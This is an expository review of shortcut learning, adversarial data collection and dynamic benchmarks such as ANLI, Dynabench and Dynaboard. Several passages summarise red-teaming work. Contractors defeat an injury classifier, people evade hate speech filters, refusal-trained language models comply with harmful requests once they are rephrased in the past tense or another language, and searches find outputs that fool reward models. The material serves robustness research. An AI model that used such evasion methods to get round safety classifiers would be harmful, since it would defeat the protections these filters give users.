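Large language models now mostly avoid the simplest of these shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on pairs designed around the same three heuristics. Without any solved examples in the prompt, it got 100% of the misleading lexical overlap pairs right, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the constituent pairs. It scored 54.3% on a set that targeted negation, compared with 85.6% on standard pairs.

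Other shortcuts are less obvious. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area. In their best-known example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar grammatical pattern.

To control the association between grammatical template and subject area, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using a distinct template for each type of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly with the usual template but only 40% when the template came from another subject area. It also showed overstability, still giving the original answer 93% of the time when key words were replaced with their antonyms.

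The Paris example is less typical than it looks. When random words filled the usual template, that model gave the original answer only 13% of the time. Its fine-tuning data also had an unnaturally strong link between template and subject. Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on ordinary datasets. They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B and GPT-4o on a set of tweets, but the results for Llama 4 Maverick varied.

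A misleading pattern in the training data doesn't always produce a shortcut, so finding one in a dataset isn't enough to show that a model uses it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web and when to run code. Some of the factual training questions, where searching was useful, contained a meaningless label. When the label appeared in school maths problems, the rate of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 percentage points. But similar labels in the maths training problems produced almost no unnecessary use of code on one set of factual questions, and at most a small increase on another.

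Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested both whether current models use the old NLI cues and whether they need them. They removed all the nouns from each pair and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (original score − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on a three-label task when nouns are removed keeps about 57% of its advantage over chance (R = 57). All the systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

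This suggests that MNLI has more usable cues than ANLI, but the datasets differ in many other ways. So a further test used 316 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. The hypotheses in 168 pairs followed MNLI's style, while those in the other 148 avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs. With only nouns and verbs left, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their advantage on the other pairs. The shortcut explanation predicts this reversal, which is otherwise hard to explain, although the two sets also differ in the length of their hypotheses.

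On the intact pairs without the usual cues, the same models scored between 93% and 98%. They could make the inference without a cue, but they also used cues when they were present. The new pairs are easy, and only one person checked the label for most of them, so the scores don't show that the models can handle inferences as hard as ANLI's. But they are clear evidence that a model can use a shortcut on a task it can do properly.

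## Whether training on adversarial data made models more robust

Inputs can differ from a model's training data in many ways, so there is more than one kind of robustness. Studies of adversarial data collection have tested models on three targets:

- *New examples from the same adversary.* People write more examples by the same method, against the same model or its retrained successor. ANLI's large gains on its own test sets are of this kind.
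- *Adversarial examples built with other models.* People are still trying to fool a model, but a different one. In *Beat the AI*, for example, questions written against BiDAF helped RoBERTa answer questions written against RoBERTa.
- *Ordinary data from other sources.* Nobody wrote these examples to fool a model. They might be search queries or questions about a textbook.

A gain on one target may not carry over to another, or even to a slightly different version of the same attack. After training on AddSent's distractors, for instance, BiDAF still failed on AddSentMod. A fair test also needs an equal amount of standard data, written about the same passages by comparable writers. Neither ANLI nor *Beat the AI* met all of these conditions.

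### A randomised comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison between adversarial and standard data collection. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model in the loop. All three groups wrote five questions per passage for the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

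Every worker earned 75 cents for five questions. Those with a model in the loop earned another 15 cents for each question that the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. Kaushik and colleagues used the rule from *Beat the AI* to decide which answers were wrong. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

Kaushik and colleagues then built matched training sets. If k of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, that passage contributed k questions to each of three sets:

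- the *fooled* set got the k questions that had fooled BERT;
- the *random* set got k of the same group's five questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT;
- the *standard* set got k of the five questions written with no model in the loop.

Each set had about 11,300 training questions. They built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions each. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times and averaged the scores. For data from other sources, they used the 12 datasets in MRQA.

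The table gives RoBERTa's exact match scores after training on the sets collected with BERT in the loop. The last row is a simple mean over all 12 outside datasets, five of which also have their own rows.

| Test | Fooled | Random | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| New standard questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
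| *Beat the AI*, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| DROP (numbers and comparisons) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Mean of 12 outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

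Training on questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's score on new questions of that kind by 6 points over standard training. It also raised its scores on the three *Beat the AI* sets by 6 to 10 points, although different people had written those questions for another project. But it lowered its scores on 11 of the 12 outside datasets.

BERT had a higher exact match score on all 12 outside datasets after training on the standard questions than after training on the random questions or those that had fooled it. On BioASQ, for example, it scored 35.1 after standard training and 23.5 after training on the questions that had fooled it, and on seven datasets the difference was more than 10 points. Training on those questions did not reliably help on adversarial tests either. It raised BERT's score from 9.1 to 11.0 on questions written against RoBERTa but lowered it from 30.1 to 25.1 on those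 written against BiDAF. BERT's scores also varied much more between runs after this training, so it may have had trouble learning from questions it had gotten wrong.

Training ELECTRA on the questions that had fooled it did not raise its score on the questions written against RoBERTa. It scored 10.2, compared with 10.3 after standard training. Training RoBERTa on the questions that had fooled ELECTRA raised its score on the same test from 12.1 to 16.4.

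DROP is the clear exception among the outside datasets. RoBERTa scored almost 14 points higher on it after training on the random adversarial questions than after standard training. ELECTRA gained about 4 points and BERT gained nothing. DROP was also collected with a model in the loop, so the result fits the general pattern that adversarial data helps on adversarial tests. The adversarial questions may also have helped because more of them required numerical reasoning, which DROP tests. In samples of 100 questions from each set, Kaushik and colleagues found that 18 of the random adversarial questions required it, compared with 11 of the questions that fooled the model and 7 of the standard ones.

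### Trying to fool a model, and succeeding

Adversarial data collection gives writers a reason to look for hard questions, then discards the questions that the model answers correctly. The random set makes it possible to separate these two effects. The difference between the random and standard sets measures the effect of looking for hard questions, and the difference between the fooled and random sets measures the effect of keeping only the questions the model got wrong. The table makes both comparisons using RoBERTa's exact match scores.

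| Change in points | Mean of the three *Beat the AI* sets | Mean of the 12 outside datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers tried to fool BERT | +9.3 | −1.3 |
| Only the successful questions were kept | −0.7 | −4.6 |

So asking people to fool a model produced the whole benefit on adversarial tests, and discarding the questions that failed to fool it caused most of the harm on other data. Kaushik and colleagues also conclude that the process of trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. If they are right, including failed attempts in ANLI's training set was a good choice.

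The two kinds of adversarial set overlapped a lot, which makes the effect of selection more striking. The BERT model in the loop got only 29.6% of the random test questions exactly right, so the random set must have contained many questions that had fooled it. It got only 32.5% of the standard questions right, so people who weren't trying to fool BERT wrote questions that were almost as hard for it, at least about these passages. BERT had been trained on search queries, which are probably quite different from a crowdworker's questions about a passage.

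Selecting questions that fooled a model may do harm partly by making the questions less varied. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 random adversarial questions and 50 that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so a model trained on BERT's failures sees few examples of a very common kind of question.

Errors are another likely cause. A worker earned the bonus whenever the model's answer differed enough from the worker's, and other people checked only about 20% of the questions. Workers could therefore earn the bonus with an unclear question or a wrong answer, and such questions were more likely to end up in the fooled set. Some workers also ignored an instruction not to ask about the passage as a piece of text. One asked for the number "one digit less" than the largest number in the passage. For ANLI,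 by contrast, a worker earned the bonus only after other people had confirmed the label.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data. Over more rounds, people would use up the obvious questions and the model would keep improving, so the results might change. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make that feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, all from old books on Project Gutenberg, about subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday.

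The task was NLI with two labels, entailed or not entailed. Three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about the paragraphs:

- *No model.* Workers wrote hypotheses in the standard way.
- *Fixed model.* Workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, which stayed the same throughout.
- *Updated model.* Workers started with the same RoBERTa, but Wallace and colleagues retrained it after every round on everything the group had written so far.

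Each round took about a day, and each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, for a total of 11,000 per group. Three other people labelled each hypothesis, and Wallace and colleagues kept it if all three agreed. Otherwise, two more people labelled it, and it was kept if four of the five agreed. This left about 7,700 hypotheses in the group without a model, 7,100 in the group with the fixed model and 6,900 in the group with the updated one.

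The hypotheses changed noticeably. In the last round, a worker writing without a model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which the model got wrong. Both are true according to the paragraph, but the second requires counting relatives.

The main test set contained about 1,000 hypotheses on the same ten paragraphs. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of them, and five other specialists wrote the rest, all with no model in the loop. Crowdworkers got 93.2% of them right.

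For the first four rounds, the model trained on standard data was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on the adversarial groups' data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard model was about 79% accurate. The updated-model data also had about 10% fewer examples than the standard data. The model trained on the fixed-model data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

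An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one because people took longer to write and check it, so the fair comparison is between ten rounds with the updated model and 20 without a model. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial data better value, because extra standard examples added little once accuracy had levelled off. With a budget for only a few rounds, however, standard data would have been both cheaper and better.

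To find out why the adversarial data won, they compared samples of equal size from the three groups.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
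| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailed, when nearly all words occur in the premise (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

The updated-model data was the most varied and the most complex. Its sentences became more complex from round to round, while those of the other two groups stayed about the same. This fits the idea that an improving model leads people to find new kinds of examples. But the differences in vocabulary are small, and nobody tested which of these properties made the data better for training.

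The hypothesis-only scores are weaker evidence of fewer artifacts than they seem. The most common label made up 58.5% of the standard data but 54.6% of the updated-model data, so part of the difference in scores comes from more balanced labels. Each paragraph also had hundreds of examples, so a model could learn facts about the Faraday family from the hypotheses, and using those facts differs from relying on an annotation artifact.

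Wallace and colleagues also trained a different network, ALBERT, on each group's data. Its score rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the no-model data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The examples therefore also helped a model that nobody had tried to fool, but the advantage of the updated-model data over the no-model data shrank to 2.7 points. The fixed-model data gave more than half of that advantage.

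The 20 rounds made RoBERTa better at judging new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs it had trained on, but not about other texts. On HANS and MNLI's mismatched genres, the three final models scored about the same as the model they started from.

The main test may also have favoured the adversarial data. Its writers meant it to be challenging and loosely followed the categories that Williams and colleagues had used to analyse ANLI. It was probably harder and more varied than what crowdworkers write by default, though not strictly adversarial.

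### Synthetic questions and a new attack

A stored adversarial test set records how an older model failed. People who attack a retrained model can adapt to it, so a new attack tests more directly whether the model has become harder to fool. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used both kinds of test in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*.

They wanted more adversarial questions than people could afford to write, so they trained a language model to imitate AdversarialQA, the data from *Beat the AI*. Their program worked in three steps:

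1. One network picks out phrases in a passage that could be answers.
2. A second network, trained on a mixture of SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions, writes a question for each phrase.
3. Six question answering models answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the program discards the question.

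The third step removes many bad questions, but it may also discard some good ones that were simply too hard for the six models.

For the new attack, they randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of four RoBERTa models and didn't tell them which. An expert checked every question that fooled a model. To stop a few prolific workers from dominating the result, Bartolo and colleagues calculated the verified model error rate for each worker and then averaged over the n workers:

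average error rate = (1/n) × Σ (verified model errors of worker i / questions written by worker i)

| RoBERTa's training data | F1 on stored questions written against RoBERTa | Average error rate in the new attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 17.6 |
| The above and 314,811 synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| The above and 1.5 million synthetic questions on other passages | 57.8 | 12.3 |

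Scores on the stored questions poorly predicted the error rate in the new attack. Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled the score but lowered the error rate by only 3 points. Adding synthetic questions then raised the score by 5 points and halved the error rate. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that stored tests may understate improvements in robustness. The stored questions did understate the improvement from the synthetic questions, but they greatly overstated the improvement from the human-written questions in AdversarialQA.

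It isn't clear how much of the final improvement came from the adversarial style of the questions and how much from their number, because no model in the new attack had been trained on as many ordinary synthetic questions. An earlier experiment suggests that style matters. It trained RoBERTa on 87,598 synthetic questions and no human-written ones. RoBERTa scored 33.3 F1 on the stored questions when the question generator had been trained on AdversarialQA, and 22.3 when the generator had been trained on SQuAD. On SQuAD, RoBERTa scored 2.5 points lower with the adversarial style.

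### Filters that people try to get past

Hate speech filters need to resist new attacks because people who post hate speech often look for wording that a filter will miss. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write about 41,000 messages over four rounds, some hateful and some not, and retrained a RoBERTa filter after each round. The model in the loop misclassified 54.7% of the messages in the first round, 34.3% in the second, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth.

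These rates aren't fully comparable. From the second round on, half of the messages were existing ones that annotators had edited slightly to reverse the label, without seeing the model's answers. The annotators also became more skilled, so the lack of progress between the last two rounds doesn't show that the filter had stopped improving.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested their filters on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short messages that tests 29 specific abilities, such as recognising that a message quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first filter to 95% for the last. The first filter's low score wasn't due to a lack of data, since it had trained on almost 469,000 messages from 11 existing datasets. But in the second round, they had given annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests similar ones, so they warn that it may not be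 fully independent. They also had no group that wrote the same number of messages without a model, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on adversarial collection.

The most demanding of these projects came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They treated every missed injury as a catastrophe, so rare failures mattered more than the average score.

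Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on fan fiction, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased these, and contractors then rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Each time, the researchers replaced part of the original training data with the new examples, so the total stayed at 166,210. By the end, about 11% of the data was adversarial.

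| | First classifier | Final classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The final classifier took about twice as long to fool, but a contractor with the tool could still do it in less than half an hour. One researcher rated the severity of the failures and found the remaining ones somewhat milder. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the first classifier, a character tells another to look at a missing hand and adds that it was "your only one". In the worst of ten that fooled the final classifier, the text only implied that a character's father had died. Team members who attacked the classifiers with different strategies found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

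The classifier did no worse on ordinary stories, but it had little room to do better. The results show that adversarial training did no serious damage there, but two misses are too few to tell whether it helped. Both classifiers also used a very cautious threshold that rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations.

Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training had not yet removed. In Dinan and colleagues' study of offensive messages, by contrast, retraining seems to have introduced some new weaknesses.

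### Large language models

More recent work has applied adversarial training to large language models, mostly with programs as the adversary. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during its training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for answers that get high scores but are probably bad. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs of such answers and better ones to the original training data, trained a new reward model and searched again. They stopped after two rounds because the search no longer succeeded. The training worked against this search, but a different one might still have found bad answers with high scores.

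*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that adversarial training usually generalises badly. Models trained to refuse harmful requests can still comply when the same request is in the past tense or in another language. The paper attributes this to small training sets that cover very little of what people can write, and proposes drawing training prompts from a generative model instead. The failure resembles BiDAF's failure on AddSentMod, where changing a detail that shouldn't matter made the attack work again.

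*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes adversarial training meant to make AI agents protect the interests of the people they act for. After this training, Qwen3 4B's score on the school maths problems of GSM8K rose from 88.9% to 92.6%, and it improved slightly on two harder maths tests and a test about stories. These results come from one model and a single training run. The tests have little to do with loyalty, so they measure side effects of the training more than robustness.

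Language models can also write and check adversarial data in place of people. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hypotheses and kept those that RoBERTa got wrong, provided three other models all agreed on the label. Their program then sorted the failures into groups and learned which groups were most useful for retraining, with a penalty for forgetting the original task. They report that RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the starting scores are strange. They report that RoBERTa scored only 54.7% on MNLI before retraining, where Nie and colleagues' larger version scored about 91%, yet its 75.0% on ANLI was well above the larger version's scores.

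### Why the results differ

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data made models worse on most outside tests, while Wallace and colleagues found that it eventually made them better. The number of rounds of data collection explains part of the difference. In Wallace and colleagues' longer study, models trained on standard data also did better at first, so stopping after one round would have led to much the same conclusion that Kaushik and colleagues reached.

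But the studies also differed in how thoroughly they covered each passage. By the end of the fourth round, Wallace and colleagues had collected about 220 hypotheses per paragraph from each group, while Kaushik and colleagues' BERT training sets had about three questions per passage. Writers presumably run out of obvious ideas and start repeating themselves when they write hundreds of sentences about one paragraph in the standard way, but not when they write only five. A model in the loop gives writers who have run out a reason to try something else.

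If the advantage depends on the number of examples per passage, it would be very expensive to obtain for a broad dataset. Collecting 220 questions on each of the roughly 3,400 passages in the BERT training set would take about 750,000 questions, five times as many as Kaushik and colleagues collected from all three groups. But the advantage might depend on the total number of examples or on how often the model is updated, and neither study varied these factors separately.

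Mixing adversarial and standard data solves one problem but leaves others. Kaushik and colleagues also added each of their new sets to BERT's original training data, 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match scores, again with a simple mean for the outside datasets.

| Training data | Original development set | Mean of 12 outside datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
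| Original questions | 73.5 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| Original and fooled | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Original and random | 72.8 | 47.0 |
| Original and standard | 73.0 | 47.7 |

Mixing almost completely prevented the loss on the original kind of question, as it had with SNLI and MNLI in the ANLI experiments. But adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered the average score on other sources by more than 4 points, while adding the random adversarial questions made almost no difference.

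Bartolo and colleagues had better results with SQuAD. Adding the 30,000 AdversarialQA questions to it raised RoBERTa's average exact match on six MRQA datasets from 49.2 to 53.3. More than half of that gain came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries, where the score rose from 40.5 to 54.4. SQuAD questions often repeat the passage's wording and search queries don't, so the adversarial questions may have added kinds of questions that SQuAD lacked. Kaushik and colleagues' original data already consisted of search queries, so adversarial questions may have had less to add. Bartolo and colleagues also didn't test the effect of adding an equal number of standard questions to SQuAD, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

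The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as a test of robustness. Wallace and colleagues' main test had new sentences about familiar paragraphs, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' outside datasets had new passages, often from new sources. The closest equivalents in Wallace and colleagues' study are HANS and MNLI, on which 20 rounds brought no gain. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect that adversarial data will help with ordinary text from new sources. The case for it is stronger when people will try to defeat the system, as they do with a hate speech filter. Even then, the study of synthetic questions suggests that a retrained system's score on old attacks may be misleading, so it would be better to test it with a new one.

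## Dynabench and benchmarks renewed as models improve

In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website for building *dynamic benchmarks*. People keep adding examples to these tests as models improve, whereas a static benchmark such as SQuAD keeps the same questions. Collecting adversarial examples against each new model requires live servers, people to write the examples and people to check the labels. Few groups can organise all of this alone, so Dynabench offered it in one place.

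Static benchmarks had begun to *saturate* quickly: models soon scored as high as people, and the test stopped being useful. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers needed about 18 years to reach human scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six to pass them on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and about one on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) points out that GLUE's creators had thought in 2018 that the methods of the time could not solve it. Models also soon outranked people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

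These tests differ in difficulty, so the dates show only roughly how much progress had sped up. But models can also score high on a static test by using shortcuts that the test doesn't detect, as the work on SNLI and SQuAD had shown, and a new static test may have artifacts of its own.

### From a first attempt to a released round

The researcher who runs a Dynabench task, called the *task owner*, chooses one or more strong models and usually a set of passages. A round then works much like a round of ANLI. An annotator writes an example in a web browser, sees the model's prediction almost immediately, and can explain why the model failed or might have failed. Meta AI's example for sentiment is a positive review that calls the tacos "to die for" and adds "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon!" The annotator can also see how much each word contributed to the prediction, as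 the quiz writers in *Trick Me If You Can* could. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model and, for some tasks, those that didn't.

The task owner publishes the examples, and researchers train new models on them. When new models get most of the old examples right, the owner can start another round with those models in the loop. Dynabench was new in running many tasks through one site, open to linguists and volunteers as well as paid crowdworkers.

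### The four starting tasks

The tasks were natural language inference (NLI), question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Kiela and colleagues counted ANLI's three rounds as the opening rounds for NLI and the *Beat the AI* questions as the opening round for question answering, then began a new round of each. The new NLI round had two different kinds of network in the loop at once, and the new question answering round had a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* questions. The hate speech data came from the four rounds that Vidgen and colleagues organised.

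In the sentiment task, a model labels a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model. Workers usually changed the review sentences substantially, and the edited sentences were more varied than those written from scratch.

| Task | Verified model error rate (%) | Examples | Rounds |
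| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 43.90 | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.00 | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74 | 36,406 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.24 | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues take these rates as clear evidence that NLP was far from solved, though the rates for question answering and NLI probably describe very few examples. ANLI accounts for 169,265 of the NLI examples and *Beat the AI* for 36,000 of the questions, which leaves only 1,029 new NLI examples and 406 new questions. If 342 of those NLI examples and 137 of those questions were verified errors, the rates would match the reported 33.24% and 33.74% exactly. The rate for the whole NLI dataset would be much lower, since none of ANLI's three rounds had a rate above 18.33%.

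The error rate for new NLI examples was about four times the 8.60% of ANLI's third round. The models are unlikely to have become so much worse. The new examples may have come from more skilled or more motivated writers, and Kiela and colleagues did expect linguists to find many more errors than crowdworkers.

### What the verified model error rate measures

Meta AI argues for measuring models by their verified error rate because people ultimately care how often a model fails when they interact with it. A student can pass a written exam by memorising facts, but an oral examiner can ask unexpected follow-up questions. A writer who sees the model's answers can do the same.

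However, most users aren't trying to fool a model, so its error rate under attack isn't its error rate in ordinary use. The rate under attack also depends as much on the attackers as on the model. In Bartolo and colleagues' study of writing assistants, the same ELECTRA model's error rate was up to fifteen times as high when crowdworkers tried to fool it with an assistant's help as when they wrote in the standard way.

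Skill and effort matter at least as much as tools. A 2022 contest on Dynabench asked each team to write 100 questions that would fool a question answering model. The winning team, mostly linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas, describe their method in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). They first tried many strategies, then often wrote the official questions in groups, spending five to ten minutes on each passage. Their questions fooled the model 62% of the time, a figure calculated before the organisers checked the questions.

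One question that fooled the model was about the Opry, a country music show. The passage says the show moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted it on June 13, *1935*, and the model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", apparently because the day and month matched.

The choice of passages also affected the result. Kovatchev and colleagues skipped passages that were too simple or didn't suit their strategies, and wrote several questions about the promising ones. A "who" question is harder when a passage names ten people than when it names one. They thought most of the passages were too easy, and that harder ones would have raised the error rate further.

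A fair comparison of two models therefore requires the same kind of annotators, the same passages, the same pay for success, and similar time and tools. It also requires the same rules for what counts as an error and how people confirm it. The simplest way to achieve this is to assign annotators to models at random, without telling them which model they have. Bartolo and colleagues did so when they tested their synthetic questions in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, which they believed was the first work to compare models explicitly by this rate. Comparing one round's rate with the next doesn't meet these conditions unless some annotators in the later round also attack the old model.

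Researchers have also used the model error rate to judge annotators, for whom a higher rate is better. In the slides for his talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) contrasts a rate of 0.63% in standard collection with 6.08% in assisted adversarial collection and describes the adversarial data as much higher in quality. That is true if quality means difficulty for the model, but in the same study, the data with the highest error rate did not produce the best models.

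### Dynaboard

In 2021 Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, added a system that runs models itself, so that the rankings don't rely on scores reported by their developers. A developer uploads a model, and Dynaboard tests it on the same data and the same virtual hardware as every other model. It can also run old models on new test sets. The system measures five things:

- *Performance* is accuracy, F1 or another score suited to the task.
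- *Throughput* is the number of examples processed per second.
- *Memory* is the average amount used, which Dynaboard subtracts from a 16-gigabyte maximum so that a higher number is better.
- *Fairness* is how often a prediction stays the same after a program changes a gendered word or replaces a name with one associated with another ethnic group.
- *Robustness* is how often it stays the same after spelling errors or small paraphrases.

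To combine gigabytes with percentages, Dynaboard needs an exchange rate. It orders the models by performance and compares each model xᵢ with the next one down. For a measure M, the average rate is

AMRS(M) = mean of |M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ₊₁)| / |perf(xᵢ) − perf(xᵢ₊₁)|

AMRS stands for "average marginal rate of substitution", a term from economics for how much of one good people give up to get more of another. If it is 0.5 gigabytes per point, a gigabyte saved is worth two points of performance. The overall score, the *Dynascore*, is a weighted sum:

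Dynascore(x) = Σ w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M)

By default, performance has a weight of one half and each of the other four measures has a weight of one eighth. The exchange rate for performance is 1. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The table shows some results for sentiment with the default weights.

| Model | F1 | Examples per second | Memory used (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
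| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 7.12 | 9.06 | 93.44 | 77.99 | 69.32 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 8.83 | 6.04 | 93.49 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
| Most common label every time | 35.93 | 35.14 | 1.07 | 100 | 100 | 57.94 |
| fastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

A program that ignores its input and always gives the same label beat fastText, although its F1 was 17 points lower. It got perfect scores for fairness and robustness because its answer never changes. Both measures detect only oversensitivity, so an overstable model like the ones AddSent misled could score very well on them.

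The exchange rates can also depend heavily on small differences between models. On the NLI leaderboard, ALBERT and T5 were only 0.13 points apart in F1 but 8.44 gigabytes apart in memory, a rate of about 65 gigabytes per point. The other five pairs average about 1.4 gigabytes per point. Including ALBERT and T5 raises the average to about 12, so even a model that used no memory would gain less than 0.2 points of Dynascore for its memory use. Ma and colleagues present the rates as a starting point for users to adjust, and acknowledge that the cutoff for ignoring tiny differences can change the ranking.

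The Dynascore also left out the verified model error rate, the measure that Dynabench had been built around. Ma and colleagues hoped to add it later, but they ranked models on stored test sets, including ANLI and AdversarialQA. The experiment with synthetic questions showed that scores on stored adversarial questions can be poor predictors of how a model will do under a new attack.

### Dynatask

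At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. Dynatask, which Facebook AI (2021) announced in September 2021, let researchers add one by writing a short text file that listed the task's inputs, outputs and scores. The system then generated the pages for writing and checking examples, and the tools for uploading and ranking models. An administrator had to approve each proposal, and task owners had to find and pay their own annotators.

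*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the site had 24 tasks, 589 uploaded models and 559,229 examples, to which 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed. Some tasks followed the original plan, such as one in which people wrote questions about images to fool a model. Others used only parts of the site. For example, the organisers of a machine translation contest with more than 10,000 language pairs used it to run and rank models, but not to collect data.

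### Objections and answers

One of several objections that Kiela and colleagues raised to their own approach is that people trying to fool a model will write sentences that nobody would normally write. They agreed that this is a real risk, and suggested starting from natural sentences, as in the sentiment task, and mixing adversarial data with ordinary data. Kovatchev and colleagues also found that their best questions were unusual, but argued that such questions are still fair, because someone who may not need to ask where the Opry was on a given date with the passage in front of them might well ask an automated assistant. This is a reasonable defence of using some adversarial questions as tests, but it does little to justify training on them, given the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on ordinary questions.

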